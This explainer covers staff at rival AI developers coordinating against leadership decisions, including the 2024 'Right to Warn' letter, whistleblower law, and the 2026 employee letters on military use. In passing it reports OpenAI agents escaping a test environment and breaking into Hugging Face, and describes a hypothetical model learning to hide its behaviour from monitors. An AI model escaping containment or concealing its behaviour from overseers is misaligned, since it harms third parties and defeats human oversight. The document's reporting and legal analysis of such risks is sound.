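# Coordination among staff of rival AI developers against their leadership's decisions

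## What staff coordination across AI companies is

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete hard for customers, investment and the same few researchers. Since 2024, some employees of these rival companies have begun to act together, mostly over the risks of the models they build. The companies' leadership, meaning the executives and board members who decide policy, has sometimes joined in and sometimes objected.

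A safety researcher at one AI developer might think her company is making a mistake. It plans to train a model that does more of its reasoning internally and less in written text, so people who read the text will learn less about what the model is doing. A counterpart at a rival might think the same about his own employer's next model. Contracts and statutes settle much of what the two may do about it together. For instance, neither may simply show the other the design of their employer's model, because it is confidential property. Their ability to influence the decisions also depends on leverage, which two people don't yet have just because they agree with each other.

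A New York Times report from September 2026, carried by The Irish Times, described researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise over AI risk. The report drew on a dozen employees across the companies, which is good evidence that the conversations happened but not of how many people took part.

Many of those who speak up work on safety teams, which are responsible for finding and reducing the risks of their own company's models. They test models for dangerous behaviour, study ways to monitor them and investigate when something goes wrong. The company they may have to criticise pays them, sets the rules on what they can disclose and can dismiss them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that OpenAI no longer trusted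 him, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Safety staff can also appeal past their managers. The three did so within OpenAI, addressing a letter to its board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* recounts.

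### What counts as a staff coalition

A staff coalition is a group of employees from two or more AI developers who act together on a shared aim without direction from their companies. Members need not work on safety teams. Former employees often take part too, but a group made up only of former employees is less of a threat to an employer because none of its members can refuse to do work for the company.

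Staff coordination is different from agreements between the companies themselves. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later described a plan by the same three companies for a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Executives can commit their firms to such a body, whereas members of a staff coalition can bargain only with their own names and their own work.

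A protest inside one company doesn't count either, however large it is. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to quit over the board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was back within days. *OpenAI Basically Unionizes* (Wolfe, 2023) likened the episode to the birth of a union. More recently, Google DeepMind's employees in the United Kingdom voted to unionise, which Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* calls a first for a frontier developer. In both cases the staff faced a single employer, and their plan didn't depend on anyone at a rival company taking action.

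A whistleblower can act alone. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook data scientist who revealed the company's internal research on the harms of its products, is the usual example. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, also acted as an individual, but his case is less clear-cut. The Irish Times quotes a colleague who wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public", so his resignation made public a view his colleagues had been sharing in private.

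Company-approved work with outsiders is the hardest activity to distinguish from a coalition, because the same people may do both in the same week. A joint paper by researchers at two developers is ordinary science if both companies have cleared it. OpenAI has signed agreements that give four outside organisations access to its models and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An employee who briefs those organisations under the agreements is acting with the company's approval.

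Consent may be narrower than the employee supposed, however. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a safety organisation that helped investigate the incident. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and he objects that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI says he and his two colleagues violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. The public record doesn't establish who is right, but it shows that assigning an employee to work with an outsider leaves open what the employee may tell them.

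### The forms of action

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, catalogued 37 kinds of action open to technology workers, from petitions and lawsuits to sabotage. His catalogue has no separate entry for action with a competitor's staff. Six forms matter most for a coalition across companies, and they run roughly in this order, from the least conflict with the employer to the most:

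1. A joint statement asks participants to put their names, and some of their standing at work, behind a shared text.
2. A shared technical standard asks them for working time, and for the patience to argue its case inside their own company.
3. An agreed disclosure to an outside body, such as a regulator or an auditor, asks them to pass on information that the employer may regard as confidential.
4. A refusal of particular work asks them to tell a manager no, and to keep saying it if the manager gives the task to someone else.
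5. A strike asks them to stop work and forgo pay, with the risk that the company will replace them.
6. A coordinated resignation asks them to give up the job, and with it any further say inside the company.

The order is only approximate. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers over the handling of information, and none of them had gone on strike. A researcher with offers from several rivals, however, may lose little by resigning, since such researchers' bargaining power comes mainly from their scarcity.

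Refusal is perhaps the least familiar item on the list. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* gives an example close to the two researchers' worry. Suppose OpenAI's leadership orders staff to switch to a looped transformer, a model design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Employees could question the order or agree among themselves not to carry it out. They could also ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built such a model, which would turn a protest at one company into a coalition.

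Technology workers have mostly used quieter methods. Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for reports of worker action at Google and Microsoft and found 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and whistleblowing to the press accounted for 33, passive internal protests such as petitions for another 33, and lawsuits for 25. As he concedes, newspapers choose what to print, so the counts are a rough guide at best. He also argues that successes like Google's cancellation of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, have become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more and write contracts that worker pressure cannot cancel. He calls for a more radical wing of the movement. The counts don't establish that this would work, since they include little information about whether the actions succeeded.

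Advocates disagree about whether the mild forms achieve anything. One contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that talking to superiors and voicing dissatisfaction "don't seem to really move the needle". Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks that outside and inside pressure together have a remarkable record for the modest effort involved, because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. Neither offers a systematic count. Joint statements are also worth taking seriously because they produce common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows who agrees, knows that the others know it, and so on. A public list of signatures can do this for a thousand people, compared with six at a private dinner. Hardly anyone will risk a strike without some assurance of this kind.

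### Against leadership and beyond it

A coalition acts against leadership when it opposes a decision that a company has made. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier developers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. The companies had chosen to require those agreements, and the signatories wanted them to stop using the agreements to silence warnings about risk.

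Staff act beyond leadership when they act where the company has no policy, or ask for more than its policy provides. One example is the push for a shared standard on monitorability, which is how far people can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes out. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a comment that credits the three dismissed researchers with a central part in efforts to get several developers to adopt such a standard. OpenAI's research leaders, in their statement defending the dismissals, agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Staff and company agreed at least on the principle, and the staff wanted to turn it into a commitment shared by all the developers.

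The distinction is less clear when executives join in. In July 2026, employees of rival developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, including the option to slow it. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reports that the employees asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic endorsed the text as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees signed and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

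Helping with the wording of a text is not the same as telling staff to sign it, so I would be wrong to leave this case out. But an Anthropic engineer who signed was hardly defying anyone, and if a company helped write the text, the signers may not have been a staff coalition.

 

The petition counts, as a coalition whose independence is weak.

Leaders' decisions can also differ from their statements. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the petition, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". In September Altman told his employees that OpenAI was willing to decelerate alongside rival developers. An OpenAI researcher who wants a slowdown may therefore agree with everything the chief executive says and still object to the training run that starts next week. Decisions are a better test than statements of whether staff are acting against leadership. Staff are doing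 so if they demand that the company stop something it is doing now, whatever its rivals do, even if executives say they support a slowdown. If staff ask only for a rule that would bind every company, an executive can sign without having to change much immediately.

Some critics distrust that second kind of request no matter who makes it. When Amodei called for binding rules again in November 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports the exchange. Employees who ask for the same rules face the same suspicion, especially if they own shares in the companies that would benefit.

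### Why winning the argument may change nothing

Suppose the researcher described at the beginning convinces her executives that the model is dangerous. They answer that if they hold back, the rival will go ahead, and the world will get the same model from a less careful company. The rival's executives give her counterpart the same answer about the first company. Both companies then build the model, even though executives at both agree that it is dangerous.

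Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. The petition's signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no developer can slow down alone. Coxon described a slightly different motive. Fortune (2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. A coalition would need to offer different assurances for each motive. A company that fears losing customers needs to know that its main competitor has stopped too, while one that considers itself the most responsible developer needs to know that no careless developer will take the lead, including those whose staff have never heard of the coalition.

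Companies have trouble giving each other such assurances. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. Staff might provide part of that assurance by refusing the same work at the same time. If enough researchers at both companies did so, neither company would gain on the other, and executives could no longer justify the work by saying the rival will do it anyway.

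A company can slow down alone for a short time, so the claim that none can is also too strong. OpenAI paused training of its own models after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. These short pauses show that staff can reasonably ask for a delay of weeks without waiting for a rival, though not that a developer could hold back for a year. Some demands barely affect the race. For example, a company doesn't fall behind its rivals by dropping a confidentiality clause.

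A longer slowdown also depends on companies outside any deal between two developers. Astral Codex Ten, which favours deals between the staffs of OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build what those two had agreed not to, but hopes such a deal would give governments a starting point. Amodei says "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". In September 2026, eleven weeks after his first public call for pacing, there was no such law, and some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely.

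## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and the law on disclosing AI risks

Two years earlier, employees had asked for much less than a halt to training. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked developers to let staff speak about risk without fear of punishment. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, one of whom, Neel Nanda, had also worked at Anthropic. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Nanda was the only named signatory then working for an AI developer, as all four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

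The group barely counts as a staff coalition, because only five of its members were current employees, spread across two companies. None of them threatened to stop work, so their leverage came almost entirely from publicity.

OpenAI's exit agreements were the immediate cause of the letter. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press took up the story, and Sayidali,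 Ganz and Koch note that the law had offered him little protection.

People were also leaving OpenAI's safety teams. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, left that May. VentureBeat reported that their departures had added to concern about OpenAI's safety policies. A week before the letter, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee and said it had started training its next frontier model.

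### The four requests

The signatories wanted companies to give up any agreement that bars criticism over risk, and to stop using vested equity to punish critics. OpenAI had conceded most of this before the letter appeared. In May 2024 it told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic promised not to use such bans to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

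Google DeepMind acted later and has done less. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's military work and told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that British colleagues then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, said he had formally raised the clause in September and nothing had changed. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. A spokesperson later said that Google had removed the post-employment restriction for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports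 that staff told The Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too. Their caution seems reasonable to the extent that a later executive could withdraw an informal promise more easily than undo a contract amendment.

The letter also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation. "Verifiably" means employees shouldn't have to take the company's word that nobody can identify them. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline, according to The Decoder, which also reported on the company's new safety committee and noted that Altman sat on it. A hotline run by the company meets, at best, the request for a way to reach the board. Anthropic has come closer to providing a way to reach an independent organisation. In autumn 2026 it agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems much like an employee's. Hindustan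 Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic told employees they should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures, which it thought especially likely to leak. This gives staff an outside organisation to talk to, but no anonymous way to do so.

The letter also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could take concerns about risk to the public as well as to the board, regulators or an independent body. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets. It is hard to measure whether a company has such a culture. More than a thousand employees signed the pacing petition in July 2026, apparently without reprisals, but this was an easy test because executives signed it too. Sayidali and colleagues point to a harder one. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a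 senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues don't claim to know that it was retaliation, but they argue that almost nobody could prove it was, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

The most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish risk-related secrets after other processes have failed. The signatories agreed that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they said, staff should stay free to go to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have accepted this. They have reason to object, since an employee would judge whether the process had failed,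 and a company can't take back a design once its competitors have read about it. But without some last resort of this kind, a company can receive a complaint and do nothing about it.

### What an employee may disclose

A promise not to disparage the company restricts the opinions employees can express, even those based entirely on public information, while a confidentiality agreement restricts the facts they can disclose. Employers often write confidentiality agreements very broadly. In 2016 a Google product manager sued over a contract that, according to Fortune (2016), defined confidential information as "without limitation, any information in any form that relates to Google" and that is not generally known. He argued that the contract stopped employees from telling each other almost anything about their work.

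Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has not signed such an agreement. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it. A model's architecture (its internal design) is an obvious example. The owner can sue for an injunction and damages, and a court can double the damages if the disclosure was wilful and malicious.

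The same Act contains an immunity, now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code. A person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality contracts or lose the right to double damages and legal fees from an employee they failed to tell.

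The letter's signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protection focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In 2024 a developer could, without breaking any statute, train a model that its own staff thought might escape human control, so an employee who reported it could not point to a "violation of law."

California has closed part of this gap with SB 53, which protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest companies reach. These developers may not silence or punish a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their activities pose "a specific and substantial danger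 to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The employee may also report violations of SB 53 itself.

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

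- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An employee worried about mass unemployment, or about a chatbot that feeds users' delusions, gets nothing from this definition.

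Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on a safety team should qualify, but an engineer who keeps the training run going probably doesn't, even if she is the first to notice a problem. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which again concerns violations of law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which he says also weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

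Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and report to their directors every quarter. The law therefore requires part of the anonymous process that the letter requested, although the channel leads to the company's own board.

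A less noticed provision of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, may help employees more. If a company promises in its framework to run certain tests before training continues, and then skips them, it has probably broken the law. An employee can then report a suspected violation of law, and the federal trade-secret immunity should apply as well. Employees can therefore safely report more when their employer has made more commitments in its framework.

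These rules might change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted it strengthened after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin says the bill would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. If Congress passed it, a California employee would have fewer violations to report, even if the law still protected employees who report dangers.

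### Protection that Congress has yet to pass

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, a wider group than SB 53 protects. They could report violations of federal law and security vulnerabilities, such as lapses that would let a foreign entity steal a model. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that violations would also include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, which the letter's signatories had described as missing from existing protections.

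The bill's sponsors wanted to protect disclosures to the federal government, including Congress, which restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements now discourage, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department did not act. According to Congress.wiki, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and the bill bans contracts that waive these rights. An employer couldn't, for instance, make an employee sign them away in return for severance pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for securities fraud.

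In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill then made little progress. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but Legal 500 still described it as pending in November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

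Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included whistleblower protections in a wider draft AI law in June 2026, but paired them with a three-year block on state laws governing model development. Trahan has since been reworking their bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that it is unclear what they will do about AI.

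European law gives whistleblowers more protection, at least on paper. In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches since 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, former staff and contractors, and in some circumstances protects people who disclose breaches publicly. A researcher in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, but would have trouble enforcing European employment rights against an American employer.

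In Britain, where many Google DeepMind researchers work, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term so far as it would stop a protected disclosure. Such disclosures can concern dangers to health and safety as well as crimes and other legal breaches. On this point, British employees were better protected in 2024 than most of the letter's American signatories. International Business Times UK reports that one Google DeepMind employee doubted the company's lifetime clause was enforceable but feared it would still silence colleagues. Even a void clause can do this, because few people want to pay a lawyer to find out whether it is enforceable.

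### One training run, three listeners

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco believes a training run is unsafe. Her tests suggest the model is learning to hide its behaviour from the people monitoring it, and she thinks a new architecture is the cause. She has told her managers, who have decided to continue. The consequences for her depend largely on whom she tells.

If the employee goes to California's attorney general, SB 53 should protect her job, because she is responsible for assessing such risks and the law lists a model evading its developer's control among them. She still needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and could reach the statute's threshold for deaths or damage, and a few worrying test results may not be enough. Her position on trade secrets is slightly weaker. Federal immunity lets her describe the architecture in confidence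 if the company has broken its own published framework, but its wording doesn't clearly cover her if the company has done something dangerous but legal. Suing an employee for speaking to the attorney general would make the company look bad, which may protect her better than the wording of the immunity does.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal immunity covers disclosures to a journalist. The employee can tell a newspaper that she thinks the company is reckless, if she isn't bound by a valid non-disparagement clause and reveals nothing confidential. Handing over the test results would probably break her contract, and describing the architecture could make her liable for disclosing a trade secret. In the European Union she might be protected if she reasonably believed there was an imminent danger to the public and was reporting a breach of EU law. In California she would rely mainly on publicity.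 That worked for Kokotajlo, but he was refusing to sign an agreement, which is easier to defend in public than passing on a secret design.

**A rival's safety team.** No American whistleblower rule described here protects her if she sends the same material to a counterpart at a competitor. SB 53 protects reports to another covered employee only if that person has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem, and a competitor's employee has no such authority at her company. The federal immunity covers only disclosures made to an official or a lawyer, or in a sealed filing. European law doesn't obviously protect her either, because a private message to a competitor is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

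Trade-secret law is meant mainly to keep secrets from competitors, since a secret design is valuable largely because they don't have it. An employee who shares a design with a rival's staff may only want them to refuse to build the same thing. Her employer can still argue that she gave its closest competitor a very valuable design, and her motive would be little defence in a civil suit. A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain, because federal law requires intent to use the secret for someone else's economic benefit.

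Her counterpart could also be liable for acquiring a trade secret while knowing that she had a duty to keep it, and so could a company that used it. A sensible company lawyer would probably tell the rival's safety team to stop reading and report the message. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers over their contacts with an outsider who was not at a rival developer, which suggests that an employer may tolerate very little outside contact.

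The lack of protection matters for a coalition because its members need to know what they are asking each other to refuse. A researcher who asks a rival's staff whether they would strike over a looped transformer may reveal that her own company plans one. She can still discuss published research, give her general opinion, or say what kinds of work she would refuse. She can also leave and join the rival, since California law voids most agreements not to compete, but she may not take her employer's secrets with her. A coalition can write a public statement or a general standard using only what its members are allowed to share, but it would have much more trouble agreeing to stop a particular training run.

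### Outside help

The safest first step is usually to consult one's own lawyer. Psst, a legal non-profit founded in 2024, offers legal support to people in technology companies and government who are thinking of coming forward. It also runs an encrypted digital safe where they can deposit information. They can ask for help immediately, or they can reduce the risk of being the only person to speak by waiting to see whether others raise similar concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, founded by Karl Koch, runs a service called Third Opinion that helps insiders put questions to independent experts without sharing confidential information. A researcher unsure whether her test results are alarming could use it to find out before risking her job.

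Neither organisation can make it lawful for an employee to send a model's architecture to a rival company. But a lawyer acting for employees at two developers might notice that both are worried about the same kind of model, and could tell each that someone at another company shares their concern without revealing either company's design. Psst built its safe for whistleblowers, and nobody has tested whether it could safely introduce employees of competing companies to each other. Even a successful introduction would give them only part of what they need, since each would know that the other was worried but not exactly what the other company was building.

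Staff could also try to get their employers to grant protections that legislatures haven't. Astral Codex Ten counts whistleblower protections among the safety issues that are also workplace issues, so a joint demand for them would be closer to the kind of collective action that labour law protects. The letter's four requests could serve as a list of demands, and the Google DeepMind staff who want the lifetime clause removed from their existing contracts are already asking for part of the first request.

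## The 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI staff on military use

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to influence their companies' upcoming decisions about what the United States military could do with their models. They didn't need to share confidential information with each other, because the Pentagon was already arguing publicly with Anthropic over the same terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human oversight. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

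In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for work where a mistake could kill someone. On surveillance, it argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, explains the worry. Domestic surveillance is limited today largely by the effort of pulling together everything the government holds on one person, and AI could make that effort trivial. An agency might do this without breaking any law, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have reassured Anthropic much.

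The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. That is a reasonable concern for a military. Irpan, who sided with Anthropic, accepts that the government was free to cancel the contract.

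On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without limits. The judge later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

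Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### The argument of the letter

Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon during the same weeks, and Elon Musk's company xAI had just agreed to supply its model for classified work. Hegseth had told Anthropic at the meeting on 24 February that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised its concerns. The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" later that week described much the same tactic. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).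 They added that the tactic could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. Their remedy was "shared understanding and solidarity", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

The staff asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

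The signatories' argument works if OpenAI would rather refuse and would give in only because it expects Google to. Once each company knows that the other will hold out, neither has a reason to sign. But a company might want the contract more when its rivals have turned it down, and then learning of a refusal would make it more likely to sign. Or it might fear the treatment Anthropic got, and Google's solidarity wouldn't protect OpenAI from a designation of its own. Even if each company would refuse once it knew the other would, the signatures showed only where some of the other company's staff stood, and the decision belonged to its executives.

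The signatories at Google were asking for more than company policy provided, since Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Those at OpenAI seemed at first to already have what they were asking for. Altman told employees on the Friday that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo described in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

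The letter's organisers worked for neither company and said they had no affiliation with any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They said they verified signatures, but they let signatories keep their names off the public list, and about half did. This protects employees who are nervous about being identified, provided they trust the organisers with their names. It also makes the letter less useful as pressure, because executives can't tell whether the employees they most need to keep are among the anonymous signatories.

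The signatories made no threat. Their request, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, begins "We hope our leaders will", and they didn't say what they would do if their leaders refused. The Decoder also reports that more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Google's model, Gemini. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

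By Thursday evening, Axios had counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Around the time of the deadline, Engadget counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar put it at almost a thousand.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so by Axios' figures about one in 1,200 Alphabet employees had signed the letter, and at least one in 250 at OpenAI. These fractions may understate the pressure, because most Alphabet staff don't work on training AI models. A few dozen signatures from the team that builds Gemini would matter more than several hundred from the rest of the company, but the published totals don't separate the two groups.

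### OpenAI's contract

Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Nolan describes OpenAI as "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI of lying about them. Altman had just said that his company shared Anthropic's red lines, so the two chief executives disagreed about what the contract protected. Amodei's description of the deal is hardly neutral, since he was a competitor who had just lost the customer.

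On 28 February Altman called the designation of Anthropic "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. He later acknowledged that the timing of OpenAI's own deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*.

The best-known dissenter inside OpenAI was Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work since November 2024 and resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about haste, and the letter's signatories had reason to share it. According to Engadget's figures, little more than 50 OpenAI employees had signed by about the time the company made its decision. Roughly half of the eventual signatures at the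 two companies came after that count, and many of the later signatories must have been protesting against a contract that already existed.

OpenAI's deal doesn't fit the letter's theory well. Anthropic had publicly announced its refusal, so uncertainty about Anthropic's position can't be why OpenAI's leaders signed the deal. They may still have been unsure about Google. But the opportunity Anthropic left behind and the penalty it suffered both explain the deal more easily than a lack of information does, and more signatures on the letter would have changed neither.

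### The employees' brief

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Within hours, a group of Google and OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in its support as *amici curiae*, outsiders who offer a court their view of a case. Gizmodo counted 37 of them. The signatories, who acted in a personal capacity, included Jeff Dean and Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later signed the pacing petition. They argued that Anthropic's two red lines were justified and that the government had used its power arbitrarily, and warned that punishing a leading American developer would damage the country's competitiveness in AI.

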